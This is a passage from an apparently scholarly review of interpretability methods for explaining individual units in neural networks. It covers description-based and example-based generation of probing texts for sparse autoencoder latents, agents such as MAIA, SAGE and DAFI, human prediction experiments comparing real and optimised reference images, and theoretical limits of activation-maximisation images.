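Researchers use language models to write new probing inputs, and image generators to turn written prompts into pictures. A short program can draw a curve at any angle, but it can't write ten different sentences about watermelons, as a language model can. The language model can work from a description of the unit or directly from examples that activate it.

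### Writing from a description

A writer model that works from a description is given only the label that the standard pipeline produced. It writes several texts that fit the label, and a program calculates the share that activate the unit. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls this share *generative accuracy* and counts a text as a success if its highest activation is more than half the maximum among the unit's ten top examples.

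A plausible label can fail this test. *SAEExplainer* describes a latent in Gemma 2 9B that Neuronpedia linked to coding syntax and web development. A text based on that label, about a button on a web page, gave an activation of 0. A text based on a more specific label, which named the programming language Dart, gave 135.5, above the latent's listed maximum of 80.6.

The more specific label came from a model trained on such tests. For each latent, the model proposed several labels, a second model wrote texts for each label, and training favoured the label whose texts reached the highest activation. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the trained model's labels had a generative accuracy of 46%, compared with 40% for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 21% for Neuronpedia's default labels. But training scores each label only by its best text, so a label that lists several things can score highly even if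 only one of them activates the latent. The Dart label also mentioned a particular file and the words "async" and "Future". The successful text contained all of these, so it doesn't show which of them activated the latent.

Low generative accuracy is harder to interpret than high accuracy. Suppose the label is "harmful requests" and only four of ten new harmful requests activate the latent. The label may be too broad, perhaps because the latent responds only to requests about weapons. Or the label may correctly describe what the activating examples have in common, but the latent fails to activate on many similar requests. A better label would fix the first problem, but it would not make the latent activate on more requests.

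*SAEExplainer* attributes consistent failure to the label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, accept this for neurons, because a neuron is part of the network and its label only has to describe what it does. But a latent is a learned approximation of something in the network, so the failure can also come from the latent itself.

### Writing from examples

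Tian and colleagues removed the ambiguity by leaving out the description. They searched 2 million tokens of text for passages that activate a latent, then kept the ten with the highest activations and five from an importance-weighted sample. Each passage included ten tokens on either side of the activating one. They marked the activating tokens and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write new texts that kept what the examples had in common and varied only in the ways the examples did. They then ran ten new texts through the network. The latent's *sensitivity* is the share of those texts that activate it.

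In early trials, adding an automatic description to the request made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. The researchers think this happened because some descriptions were too general.

Their main test used a sparse autoencoder with about a million latents, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They sampled 10,000 latents and kept the 2,061 that had at least 15 activating examples and still activated on at least 90% of their shortened passages. The second condition excluded latents that depend on longer passages, because these would fail on short texts for a reason unrelated to their reliability.

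Most of the remaining latents had high sensitivity. But among the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test of interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. So about 6% of the latents that looked easy to interpret failed to activate on at least half of the texts that resembled their activating examples, a problem that those examples alone could not have revealed.

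Ten texts give only a rough estimate for a single latent. A latent that fires on 70% of similar texts will score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time by chance, so some of the 82 may be more reliable than they seem. A latent that fires on 90% of them would almost never score so low.

The result also depends on GPT-4.1-mini having written good imitations. Human raters, including at least one author, checked this by comparing 102 texts with the activating examples of interpretable latents, without knowing where each text came from. They judged 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a latent "indistinguishable" from its examples, compared with 83% of 24 genuine activating texts. They rated only one of the 62 as unrelated, and all 16 texts written for a different latent as unrelated or weakly related.

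This is good evidence that most of the failures did not come from poor imitation, at least by human standards. But differences that people ignore can still affect a network. About 30% of the generated texts had five or fewer tokens before the one meant to activate the latent, and failures were more common among these texts. Eight interpretable latents had a sensitivity of zero, three of them possibly because their texts began with the target words.

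### Why larger dictionaries score lower

Tian and colleagues also compared dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for autoencoders with about 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. At each size, autoencoders that let more latents fire at once had higher sensitivity. Among smaller autoencoders of seven designs, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, those with larger dictionaries were also less sensitive.

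One possible cause is *absorption*. In a small dictionary, a latent for mathematics might fire on all mathematical text. A larger dictionary may also have a latent for algebra, whose direction can include the part that represents mathematics in general. The sparsity penalty is then smaller when only the algebra latent fires than when both do, so the mathematics latent stays at zero on algebra, though its label still fits every text that activates it. The researchers mention absorption as a known cause of poor sensitivity but do not measure how much of the decline it explains.

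The filters complicate the comparison because they excluded 51% of the latents in the smaller dictionaries and 79% in the largest. The latents that remain are relatively common and respond to patterns that fit in a short passage. If rarer or more complex latents are less sensitive, the reported averages are too high, especially for the largest dictionary, and the real decline is steeper. It is also possible that they are more sensitive and the real decline is smaller.

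The decline remained when the researchers changed the 90% cut-off and when they weighted the latents so that every dictionary had the same mix of common and rare ones. Neither check covers latents too rare to supply 15 examples.

### Agents that experiment on image networks

In the tests so far, the writer model produces all its inputs at once. An *agent* is a language model that can use tools repeatedly, so it can read the result of one experiment before designing the next, as the researchers who studied the curve neurons did.

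*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, an early agent of this kind. It used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, and wrote short programs to run its experiments. MAIA could retrieve the 15 ImageNet images that most strongly activated a neuron, generate images from written prompts, and edit existing images, for example by giving a horse the horns of an antelope. It could also have a fresh copy of GPT-4V describe a set of images without access to the earlier experiments, which reduced the risk of confirmation bias.

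The researchers built 85 artificial neurons from an object detector to test MAIA against known answers. Some responded to one concept, some to either of two unrelated concepts, such as trains and instruments, and some to a concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges preferred MAIA's descriptions in 73% of comparisons with MILAN, a system that labels the top images in a single pass, and in 53% of comparisons with human experts who had used the same tools as MAIA.

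MAIA did worse when the researchers removed either the real images or the ability to generate new ones. It did best when it started with real examples and then tested its hypotheses on synthetic images. Replacing the image generator with a better one, DALL-E 3, also improved the results, which suggests that the tools were limiting MAIA's performance. The original generator and editor sometimes failed to produce what MAIA had requested, so a low activation could reflect a bad image instead of a wrong hypothesis. Edits that removed something were a particular problem, so the researchers told MAIA to request a replacement, such as a plain shirt instead of a bow tie.

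### Scoring descriptions with generated images

The study included 300 real neurons from three image networks. No correct descriptions were known for these neurons, so Rott Shaham and colleagues scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's response to new images.

Every neuron had one description from MAIA and one from MILAN, and a quarter of the neurons also had one from a human expert. For each description, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron if the description was right, and seven for neutral images. A neuron with three descriptions therefore had a pool of 42 prompts. A separate copy of GPT-4 then picked the seven prompts from the pool that fitted each description best and the seven that fitted it least. If a description is good, images generated from the best-fitting prompts should activate the neuron strongly, and images from the worst-fitting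 prompts should activate it weakly. MAIA's descriptions did better than MILAN's on all three networks, and often about as well as the experts'.

The shared pool makes the test harder than using only each description's own prompts, because the images for one description can expose a mistake in another. But if every description contains the same mistake, the pool may have no images that reveal it. The neutral images are also easy to reject. For a neuron that seems to respond to masks, they might show a red bus or a field of flowers, which do little to show whether the neuron also responds to objects that resemble masks.

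Later systems use generated images in similar ways. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), an agent generates new images to test its own conclusion, then decides whether to do more experiments. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies the idea to neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys, using a network that predicts their responses. A language model describes the images that excite a neuron most and those that suppress it most, and an image generator draws new images from these descriptions, so the test covers inhibition too. MAIA itself is still in use. *AnyBottle* (October 2026) gave a version of it similar tools, advised it to try only one to three prompts or edits at a time, and made it conclude after 25 rounds.

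### Agents that experiment on language models

Han and colleagues built a text agent, also called SAGE. Two newer agents followed. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) introduced InterpAgent in May, and *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced DAFI in September. All three write texts, read the activations and revise their descriptions, but their other tools and their tests differ.

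| Agent | Tools and test inputs | Tested on | Single pass | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | Top ten examples; its own test sentences | 120 latents from three models | Generative accuracy of 0.30 | 0.59 |
| InterpAgent | Top examples; 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 matched controls | 60 to 1,600 latents, depending on the writer model | Ranked best for 17% to 37% of latents | Ranked best for 64% to 83% |
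| DAFI | Stored examples; scans of the whole vocabulary; changes to the latent's activation | 250 latents from Gemma 2 2B | Input score of 83.3% | 93.3% |

SAGE starts with four hypotheses about a latent and writes a sentence to test each. Based on the activation, it then accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis, or keeps it and tries another sentence. One latent had the label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", which should have activated the latent if the label was right, but neither did. It concluded that the latent responds specifically to "can't".

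The gain in generative accuracy probably overstates how much SAGE improves the descriptions. SAGE revises its descriptions until the texts it writes from them activate the latent, and generative accuracy measures nearly the same thing. When Han and colleagues used the descriptions to predict activations on unseen real text, the average correlation rose only from 0.64 to 0.71.

InterpAgent can also correct serious omissions. In one case, the original description included expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting but left out that the text was in informal French. When two descriptions do about equally well, the agent reports both and marks the latent as polysemantic.

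InterpAgent's percentages are weak evidence that revising helps, because each original description is compared with up to four revisions. If all five were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time. A revision came first for 79% of latents with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. With GPT-4o mini, the figure was only 64%, so if there were four revisions each time, its original descriptions were better than its typical revision.

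DAFI's *input score* combines two measurements. The agent writes positive texts, which should activate the latent if the description is right, and boundary texts, which are close in meaning but should not. If A is the share of positive texts that activate the latent and B is the share of boundary texts that don't, the score is their harmonic mean:

S = 2AB / (A + B)

Suppose a description excludes too much, so that every positive text activates the latent but eight of ten boundary texts do too. Then A = 1 and B = 0.2. The harmonic mean is 0.33, compared with an ordinary average of 0.6, so a description needs to do well on both kinds of text to get a high score. During revision, the average A rose from 0.87 to 0.94 and the average B from 0.80 to 0.93.

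In a direct comparison on 100 latents, DAFI scored 91.4% and SAGE 78.3%, at similar cost. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, reached 94.0% on 25 latents when it had no spending limit, but used about 18 times as many tokens per latent as DAFI.

As with SAGE, the measure that guides DAFI's revisions is also the one that Liu and colleagues report. When the score is low, DAFI can rewrite the positive texts as well as the description, and it keeps the best result from up to ten rounds. Some of its gain may therefore come from finding texts that suit a description. A fairer final test would use new texts from a different writer model.

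### What the writer model leaves out

A language model tends to repeat certain words and subjects, so its texts are less varied than real ones. Tian and colleagues found that 28% of pairs of generated texts for the same latent shared a run of at least two tokens, compared with 18% of pairs of real examples. Requesting all the texts at once gave more variety than requesting them separately, presumably because the model's context then included the texts it had already written. Even so, the paper's sensitivity scores apply to the kind of text that GPT-4.1-mini tends to write.

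A description that is too broad is hard to detect when the test inputs lack variety. If the made-up fur unit were labelled "animals", a writer model asked for ten pictures of animals might choose only furry mammals, since the request doesn't specifically call for furless animals such as frogs. The label would then get a perfect score.

As with real examples, the remedy is to look for inputs on which the description should fail. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) report in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that automatic descriptions tend to be too broad, and that inactive sentences similar to the activating ones are more effective at exposing this. A writer model can also try to produce texts that activate the latent without fitting the description, and texts that fit the description without activating the latent. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) give an example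 of each in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, another version of the study of reasoning latents described earlier. A casual complaint about a noisy coffee machine activates a supposed reasoning latent, and a piece of mathematical reasoning doesn't. Testing only texts that fit the label "reasoning" could have missed the activation on the complaint. Lamsiyah and colleagues reserve their highest rating for descriptions that survive deliberate counterexamples as well as hard negatives.

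A description that is too narrow can pass even these tests. In the 45 stored examples for one of DAFI's latents, the activating token was mostly the English word "the", so the latent fires on "the" in at least some contexts. But DAFI's best description was "Italian prepositional articles", such as "nel" and "nella", which mean "in the". It scored 100% on both positive and boundary texts. The positive texts came from the description, so they contained only Italian articles, and the boundary texts evidently included no English example that activated the latent.

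DAFI first found the Italian words without needing a writer, by placing each of the 255,994 ordinary tokens in Gemma 2 2B's vocabulary after the beginning-of-text marker and recording which ones activated the latent. Twenty-two did, and none of them appeared in the stored examples. For a single latent, such scans process about an eighth as much text as the search that produced Neuronpedia's examples. For 100 latents, they process almost twice as much as the search, because it covers every latent at once while some of the scans serve only one.

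The results of scanning the whole vocabulary still depend on the words around each token. For another latent, none of the 255,994 tokens activated it on their own. When DAFI put "Despite" before each token, 39 did, including "soundness" and "flawless".

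## Which inputs best help people predict a unit's response?

A probing input from any source is useful to a person only if they learn something from it. Researchers can test this by showing people some inputs for a unit and asking them to predict the unit's response to new ones.

### The two-image task

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, turned this idea into an experiment on InceptionV1. Each participant saw *reference images* for one channel. Usually, one side of the screen showed nine images that activated the channel strongly, and the other side showed nine with very low activations. Between them were two new photographs, the *query images*. The participant chose the one they thought activated the channel more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

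The references were either real photographs from ImageNet or images optimised with the method from *Feature Visualization*, but the queries were always photographs. Ten people who knew about image networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. The second had 23 participants, covered 80 channels and varied the number of references. In 2021, some of the same researchers repeated the first experiment online with 260 people and fewer channels.

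| Experiment | References shown | Correct with real references | Correct with optimised references |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nine high, nine low | 92% | 82% |
| Second | One high | 73% | 65% |
| Second | Nine high, nine low | 91% | 72% |
| Online repeat | Nine high, nine low | 84% | 65% |

In the first experiment, participants who saw no reference images scored close to 50%, so the optimised images clearly helped. Real images helped more, and participants who answered correctly were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with them. The ten experts and 13 lay people in the second experiment did about equally well (p = 0.44). Channels that the researchers had picked for their clear optimised images were only slightly easier than randomly chosen ones, and real images still helped more with the picked channels.

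There were exceptions. For one channel, four of ten people were right with optimised references and nine with real ones, while for another, nine were right with optimised references and four with real ones. Ten answers are too few to say much about a single channel, but optimised images may be the better choice for some channels.

The optimised images also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimisation once the activation matched that of the photographs, but the resulting images showed hardly anything recognisable. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the optimised images were less helpful because of their style or because they activated the channels so strongly.

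### Why extreme query images make the task easy

The researchers wanted to know how well people could do under the best conditions, so they chose queries from opposite ends of a ranking of 50,000 photographs by activation. One query came from the 20 photographs with the lowest activations, and the other had around the 100th highest.

Suppose the references for the made-up fur unit are nine dogs and nine lakes, and the queries are another dog and another lake. Someone who wrongly believes that the unit detects dogs will choose correctly. So will someone who doesn't know what the dogs have in common but notices that the lake query resembles the low-activating references. A shaggy carpet (activation 2.4) and a dog with almost no fur (activation 0.3) would make a harder pair, and the person who believes that the unit detects dogs would get it wrong.

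Some participants told Borowski and colleagues that they had used this kind of elimination. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They kept the low-activating references but replaced the high-activating ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People were still right 60.0% of the time for units in ResNet-50 and 53.6% for units in ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

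Elimination raises scores, but it can't fully explain why real references did better. When participants saw a single high-activating reference and no low-activating ones, real references still did better, 73% to 65%.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Supporters of optimised images say that these images show what causes a unit to activate. Zimmermann and colleagues designed their 2021 experiment to test this claim directly, which the two-image task does not do. They took a photograph that strongly activated an InceptionV1 channel and found the positions where a plain square, 40% as wide as the picture, lowered the activation most and least. Participants saw two copies of the photograph, one with the square in each position, and chose the copy that activated the channel more. For the fur unit, the square might cover a dog's coat in one copy and a patch of sky in the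 other.

In total, 323 crowd workers took part. The results cover 18 channels and include 50 workers for each kind of reference, all of whom passed the quality checks.

| References | What participants saw | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the query images | 60% |
| Optimised | Nine images made with the 2017 method | 67–68% |
| Real | Nine top-activating photographs | 66–67% |
| Mixed | Five real and four optimised images | 66–67% |
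| Blurred | Real photographs, sharp only in the area that activates the channel most | 66–67% |

The four kinds of reference helped about equally, and none helped much. Even the blurred photographs, which marked the important area, gave no extra benefit. The two lead authors also did the task and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers.

The researchers compared these scores with four simple rules that ignore the channel. Two rules were each right 63% of the time. One chose the copy in which the square hid less of the main object, and the other chose the copy in which it covered the area with less contrast. The remaining two rules were right less often. One chose the copy with the square further from the centre, and the other used a model of where people look to choose the copy in which the square hid the less eye-catching area. The participants' choices agreed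 most with this last rule, which suggests that they often judged by what looked important in the photograph.

This is evidence against a large advantage for optimised images, but a small one could have gone unnoticed. References of any kind added only 6 to 8 points, which left little room for differences between them. Some pairs of copies also had similar activations, and people did better when the activations differed more. A square of that size often hides several things at once, so even somebody with a precise idea of what activates the unit could struggle to choose between the copies.

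### Do real references have an unfair advantage?

In the two-image task, real references and real queries come from the same collection of photographs. Participants can match backgrounds, colours or whole objects without knowing which of them activates the unit. Optimised images share fewer of these features with the queries, so participants may score higher with real references without understanding the unit any better.

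Borowski and colleagues reply that most explanations are meant to describe how a unit behaves on natural inputs. They add that if optimised images isolated what a unit is sensitive to, they should also help people predict its response to photographs.

The reply is convincing if the aim is to predict activations in normal use. But a person can predict correctly without knowing the cause, as the label "dog" for the fur unit illustrates. In the experiment with covered photographs, both queries showed the same photograph, so a general resemblance to the references was no help. The real references lost their advantage, which gives the objection some support.

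Taking the references and queries from different collections would reduce the advantage. For example, if the references were ImageNet photographs and the queries were paintings, participants would have fewer backgrounds to match. Real references might still do better, because a network may process optimised images differently from natural ones.

These experiments used only photographs as queries, so they also don't show which references would help people predict a unit's response to unnatural inputs, such as patterns made by an attacker.

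### Larger and newer networks

Networks larger than InceptionV1, which dates from 2014, might be easier to understand, because a network with more units has less need to make one unit respond to several patterns. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this with the two-image task in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks.

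| Network | What it adds to the comparison | Optimised references tested? |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | The oldest and smallest, with 6.8 million parameters | Yes |
| DenseNet-201 | More layers | Yes |
| ResNet-50 | A standard design | Yes |
| WideResNet-50 | Wider layers | Yes |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Training to resist adversarial changes | Yes |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Training on 400 million images with text | Yes |
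| ConvNeXt-B | A newer design, with 89 million parameters | Yes |
| ViT-B | A vision transformer | No |
| CLIP ViT-B | A vision transformer trained on the larger dataset | No |

With real references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. They did slightly worse on ConvNeXt and the ordinary vision transformer than on GoogLeNet, although both are newer and much better at classifying images. People did better with real references than with optimised ones in all seven networks where the researchers tested both. The researchers left out optimised images for the two transformers because they found no method they trusted.

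Optimised images helped more for the robust ResNet than for the ordinary one. This fits the idea that the search produces less noise when a network is less sensitive to adversarial patterns. Real references were far better even for the robust network.

When people saw real reference images, their confident answers were right more often than their unsure ones for almost every network, but with optimised images this was true for two networks at most. People who feel that an optimised image makes sense may therefore be no more likely to understand the unit than people who don't.

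The researchers then made the queries less extreme for ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50. They kept the same references but took the high-activating query from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. Scores with real references fell sharply even at the 99th percentile. With optimised references, which they tested only on the ordinary ResNet-50, people scored close to chance on harder queries. The units that were easiest in the original task were not always the ones that people still understood in the harder versions.

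These results matter more for everyday interpretation than the original 80%, since most activations in normal use are far below the maximum. They also suggest that people learn from top-activating examples how to recognise other extreme examples, but learn much less about the rest of the unit's range. The study did not test reference examples from across the range, which might have prepared people better for the harder queries.

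Colin and colleagues question the comparison between networks. People scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, but elimination helped them more with the ResNet. Subtracting the scores people got with uninformative references leaves 23 points for the ResNet and 27 for the transformer, which reverses their order. This correction is rough, because elimination may help less once the other references are informative, but it shows that a three-point gap between networks means little in this task. The correction does not apply directly to the comparison of real and optimised references, because Colin and colleagues did not measure how much optimised low-activating images help with elimination.

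### Newer studies with people

The studies that directly compared real and optimised references all used variants of the 2017 optimisation method, on networks from 2022 or earlier. Later studies tested newer methods, but mostly against other optimised images. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test of MACO, the method that fixes the strengths of an image's waves. The test used covered photographs and output units from three networks. Participants saw images from MACO, images from the 2017 method, or no references, so the test could not show whether MACO's images are better than real ones. Görgün and colleagues' study of VITAL, described earlier, compared optimisation methods on a similar task. In the evaluation of EnergyDPS, people rated how clear its images were but did not predict activations.

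Colin and colleagues' main experiment, from May 2026, used newer networks and a different task. There was no second query image, so participants could not answer by elimination. They saw one MACO image for a sparse autoencoder latent, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps showing where it fired in them. They then clicked where they expected it to fire in a new photograph. Other participants described the latent in their own words.

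The study covered six vision transformers and had 377 participants who passed its checks. On a scale where 50 is chance, the clicks scored 86 for an ordinary classifier, ViT-B. Four general-purpose models of about the same size scored lower:

- CLIP: 79.7
- DINOv3: 79.6
- SigLIP: 71.4
- DINOv2: 71.0

People did better with models whose latents fired in small, well-defined areas. DINOv2 had the lowest score for clicks, yet people were most confident when describing its latents. All participants saw real and optimised images together, so the study does not show which kind helped them.

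A direct comparison on current networks would need the same task, with one group shown real references and another shown images from a method such as VITAL or EnergyDPS. Until someone runs one, the 2020 and 2023 results are good evidence about the 2017 method but weak evidence about its successors.

### Low-activating images, reconstructions and a machine judge

Experiments with people are expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposed replacing the human participants with a program. In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), Gu, Beattie and colleagues used the OpenAI model GPT-5.6-Terra as the judge to find out which references help it predict the activation of sparse autoencoder latents.

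Their new kind of reference is a *reconstruction*. The program takes a photograph that activates the latent and changes the latent's activation inside the network:

new h = h + (γ − 1) · z · w

Here h is the list of activations for one patch of the photograph, z is the latent's activation there, and w is its decoder direction. Setting γ = 0 removes the latent's contribution, and setting γ = 2 doubles it. A separate network then turns the edited activations back into a picture, so the judge can compare a version with less of the latent to one with more.

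One latent's examples showed birds with pale tail feathers, so the latent could have been responding to the colour, the position of the tail or birds in flight. Raising its activation in the reconstructions turned the tail white, which suggested that it was responding to the colour.

Gu and colleagues tested latents from two image models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, on four datasets. For each combination of model and dataset, they used 1,000 latents and five pairs of photographs per latent. The two photographs in a pair had to be similar overall according to the image model, but one could activate the latent at most 15% as strongly as the other. General resemblance was therefore less useful than in the original two-image task. The table gives the percentage of pairs the judge got right with each set of references.

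| Dataset and image model | Text description of the top images | Top images | Top images and reconstructions | Top and low-activating images | Top images, low-activating images and reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds (birds), DINOv3 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds (birds), SigLIP 2 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB (birds), DINOv3 | 59.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
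| CUB (birds), SigLIP 2 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |
| Average | 63.6 | 66.8 | 67.5 | 71.7 | 72.7 |

Adding low-activating images made the largest difference, raising the score for top images by about five points on average. It also takes the least extra computation, because the same pass over the dataset finds both the highest- and lowest-activating images. Some of this gain could again come from elimination, although the similar pairs make that harder.

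Adding reconstructions to both kinds of photograph raised the score by another point on average. The score rose in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and model, so chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for a one-point gain in a single combination. The reconstructions were also imperfect, since the latent's activation moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time when the researchers fed edited pictures back into the image model.

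The judge may have been comparing pictures without working out what the latent responds to. To check this, Gu and colleagues had the model write a one-sentence description from each set of references and then predict from the description alone. On 200 bird latents, adding low-activating images to the top ones improved the descriptions, raising the score from 62.9% to 67.3%. Adding reconstructions as well left the score at 67.1%, although the same addition raised it from 69.4% to 72.9% when the judge saw the pictures themselves. The reconstructions may have helped the judge mainly to match pictures, or they may show details that one sentence can't capture. People might use them differently, but the study included no human judges. It also didn't include images optimised from noise.

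## Do optimised images show how a network handles real ones?

People predict a unit's response to photographs less well from optimised images than from real ones. One possible reason is that an optimised image may raise the "cat" score by a route through the network that photographs of cats do not use. If so, studying it would reveal little about how the network recognises a real cat. A high activation doesn't show that the route is the same. Bladon and Bent's optimised face scored far higher than a real portrait, but they stress that the model does not treat it "as a face in any everyday sense".

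Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked for such a difference in InceptionV1. They used the method from *Feature Visualization* to make images for the classifier's output units. Output units are convenient because each has a known target. For example, the "cat" unit should respond to cats.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

Their check has four steps, shown here for "cat".

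1. Run an optimised cat image and a set of photographs through the network, and record every activation in every layer.
2. In each layer, correlate the activations from the optimised image with those from photographs of cats. Call the average correlation r_opt.
3. Do the same for pairs of cat photographs (r_same) and for pairs of photographs from different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane (r_diff).
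4. Rescale the result so that layers are comparable:

score = (r_opt − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

The score is 1 if, in that layer, the optimised image resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else does. If the correlation is 0.40 between two cat photographs, 0.10 between photographs of a cat and an aeroplane, and 0.13 between the optimised image and a cat photograph, the score is (0.13 − 0.10) / (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.1. The main version of the check correlates only the rank order of the activations, so producing larger activations overall doesn't lower an optimised image's score.

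The researchers picked ten ImageNet classes at random, made ten optimised images for each, and compared a sample of pairs, because comparing all the photographs in ImageNet's validation set would have taken about 1,800 years of computing. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

The similarity score stayed near 0 for about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Some rise near the output is unavoidable, because the program optimises the image to raise the class score, and the final activations must reflect this however the earlier layers processed the image. Low scores in the earliest layers might also be harmless, since an optimised image can have unusual edges and colours and still show a cat. But the scores were also low in the middle layers, where an image with recognisable parts of a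 cat should activate some of the same units as a photograph.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar image would do as badly as an optimised one by recalculating the two baselines with photographs from other datasets, including one that contains none of the classes the network was trained on. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same unfamiliar thing still resembled each other far more than optimised images resembled photographs of their class. So ordinary unfamiliarity does not explain the result, but the cause may still be that optimised images are much further from the natural distribution than any photograph is.

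The check covers only output units, in one network and with one method. It also compares activations position by position, so part of the difference could come from layout. Photographs of a class often have the object in the middle and the ground below it, while an optimised image may repeat the object all over the picture. Averaging each channel over all positions before correlating would show how much of the difference comes from layout.

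### Why passing is not enough

If an optimised image is to show how a network processes real cats, it has to activate roughly the same units that real cats do. Passing this check is therefore necessary, but it is not sufficient, as Geirhos and colleagues show with an imaginary example. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. An optimised image of a realistic cow on grass would pass, because the network processes it like the photographs, but a viewer would conclude that the unit detects cows. Top-activating photographs pass automatically and can mislead in the same way.

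The example also shows that the check can err in the opposite direction. An image of nothing but grass would better show what the unit responds to, but it would probably score lower because it would not activate all the other units that respond to cows. The check therefore gives an image a lower score for isolating the cause of an activation, which is the main thing that supporters of optimised images claim they do. Isolation could explain a moderate score, but it is less likely to explain a score near 0, because even a picture of grass should have more in common with photographs of cows on grass than an unrelated photograph has.

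### What the highest and lowest points leave open

Better regularisers might raise the score, but Geirhos and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that applies to any method based on maximising activation. They suppose that a researcher knows which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and the values of those activations. They then ask whether this is enough to predict the unit's activation for any other input.

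Two made-up units illustrate why an optimised image can fail to show how a network handles real ones. Each unit's activation depends only on the amount of fur, f, from 0 to 1. Both have the same minimum, at f = 0, and the same maximum, at f = 1, so the same fully furry image maximises both. The first unit stays at its minimum until f = 0.5 and then rises, while the second rises immediately, reaches its maximum at f = 0.5 and stays there.

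| Fur (f) | Late unit: max(0, 2f − 1) | Early unit: 1 − max(0, 1 − 2f) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For either unit, a researcher could get the same two images, one with no fur and one with nothing but fur. At f = 0.5, however, one unit is at its minimum and the other at its maximum. The safest prediction there is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 for both units, and any other prediction is wrong by more for one of them. (The flat stretches mean that several inputs tie for the extremes, but a slight tilt would remove the ties and leave nearly the same gap.)

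The theorem generalises this example. A researcher who always guesses halfway between the minimum and the maximum is never wrong by more than half the unit's range. No rule that uses only the extremes can guarantee a smaller error, because for any unit there is another possible unit with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input. A second theorem shows that the extremes are not even enough to tell reliably whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

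Knowing more about the unit helps only if the extra knowledge is very restrictive.

| What the researcher knows about the unit | What the extremes then guarantee |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No better than the halfway guess |
| It belongs to a neural network, even a perfectly trained one | No better than the halfway guess |
| It consists of straight pieces, or only ever rises or only ever falls | No better than the halfway guess |
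| It is convex, so it never rises above a straight line between two of its points | An error of a quarter of the range is still possible |
| It is never steeper than a known limit | Something useful, if the limit is low |
| It is a weighted sum of two or more inputs, plus a constant | Exact predictions for some units, but no better than halfway for others |
| It is a straight line in a single input, or constant | Exact predictions |

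In the example, both units have a slope of 2 on their steep halves. If we knew that the slope never exceeded 1, only a straight line could connect the two extremes, and every prediction would be exact. With a limit of 1.5, the activation at f = 0.5 could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75.

Optimised images also fail for a weighted sum, which is more surprising because nothing about such a unit seems hidden. Suppose one unit computes 0.9f + 0.1(1 − a) and another computes 0.1f + 0.9(1 − a), where f is the amount of fur and a is the amount of water. Both reach their maximum of 1 for fur without water and their minimum of 0 for water without fur. But a furry dog surrounded by water (f = 1, a = 1) gives the first unit an activation of 0.9 and the second 0.1. The optimised images show that both fur and water affect each unit, but they don't show which has the larger effect.

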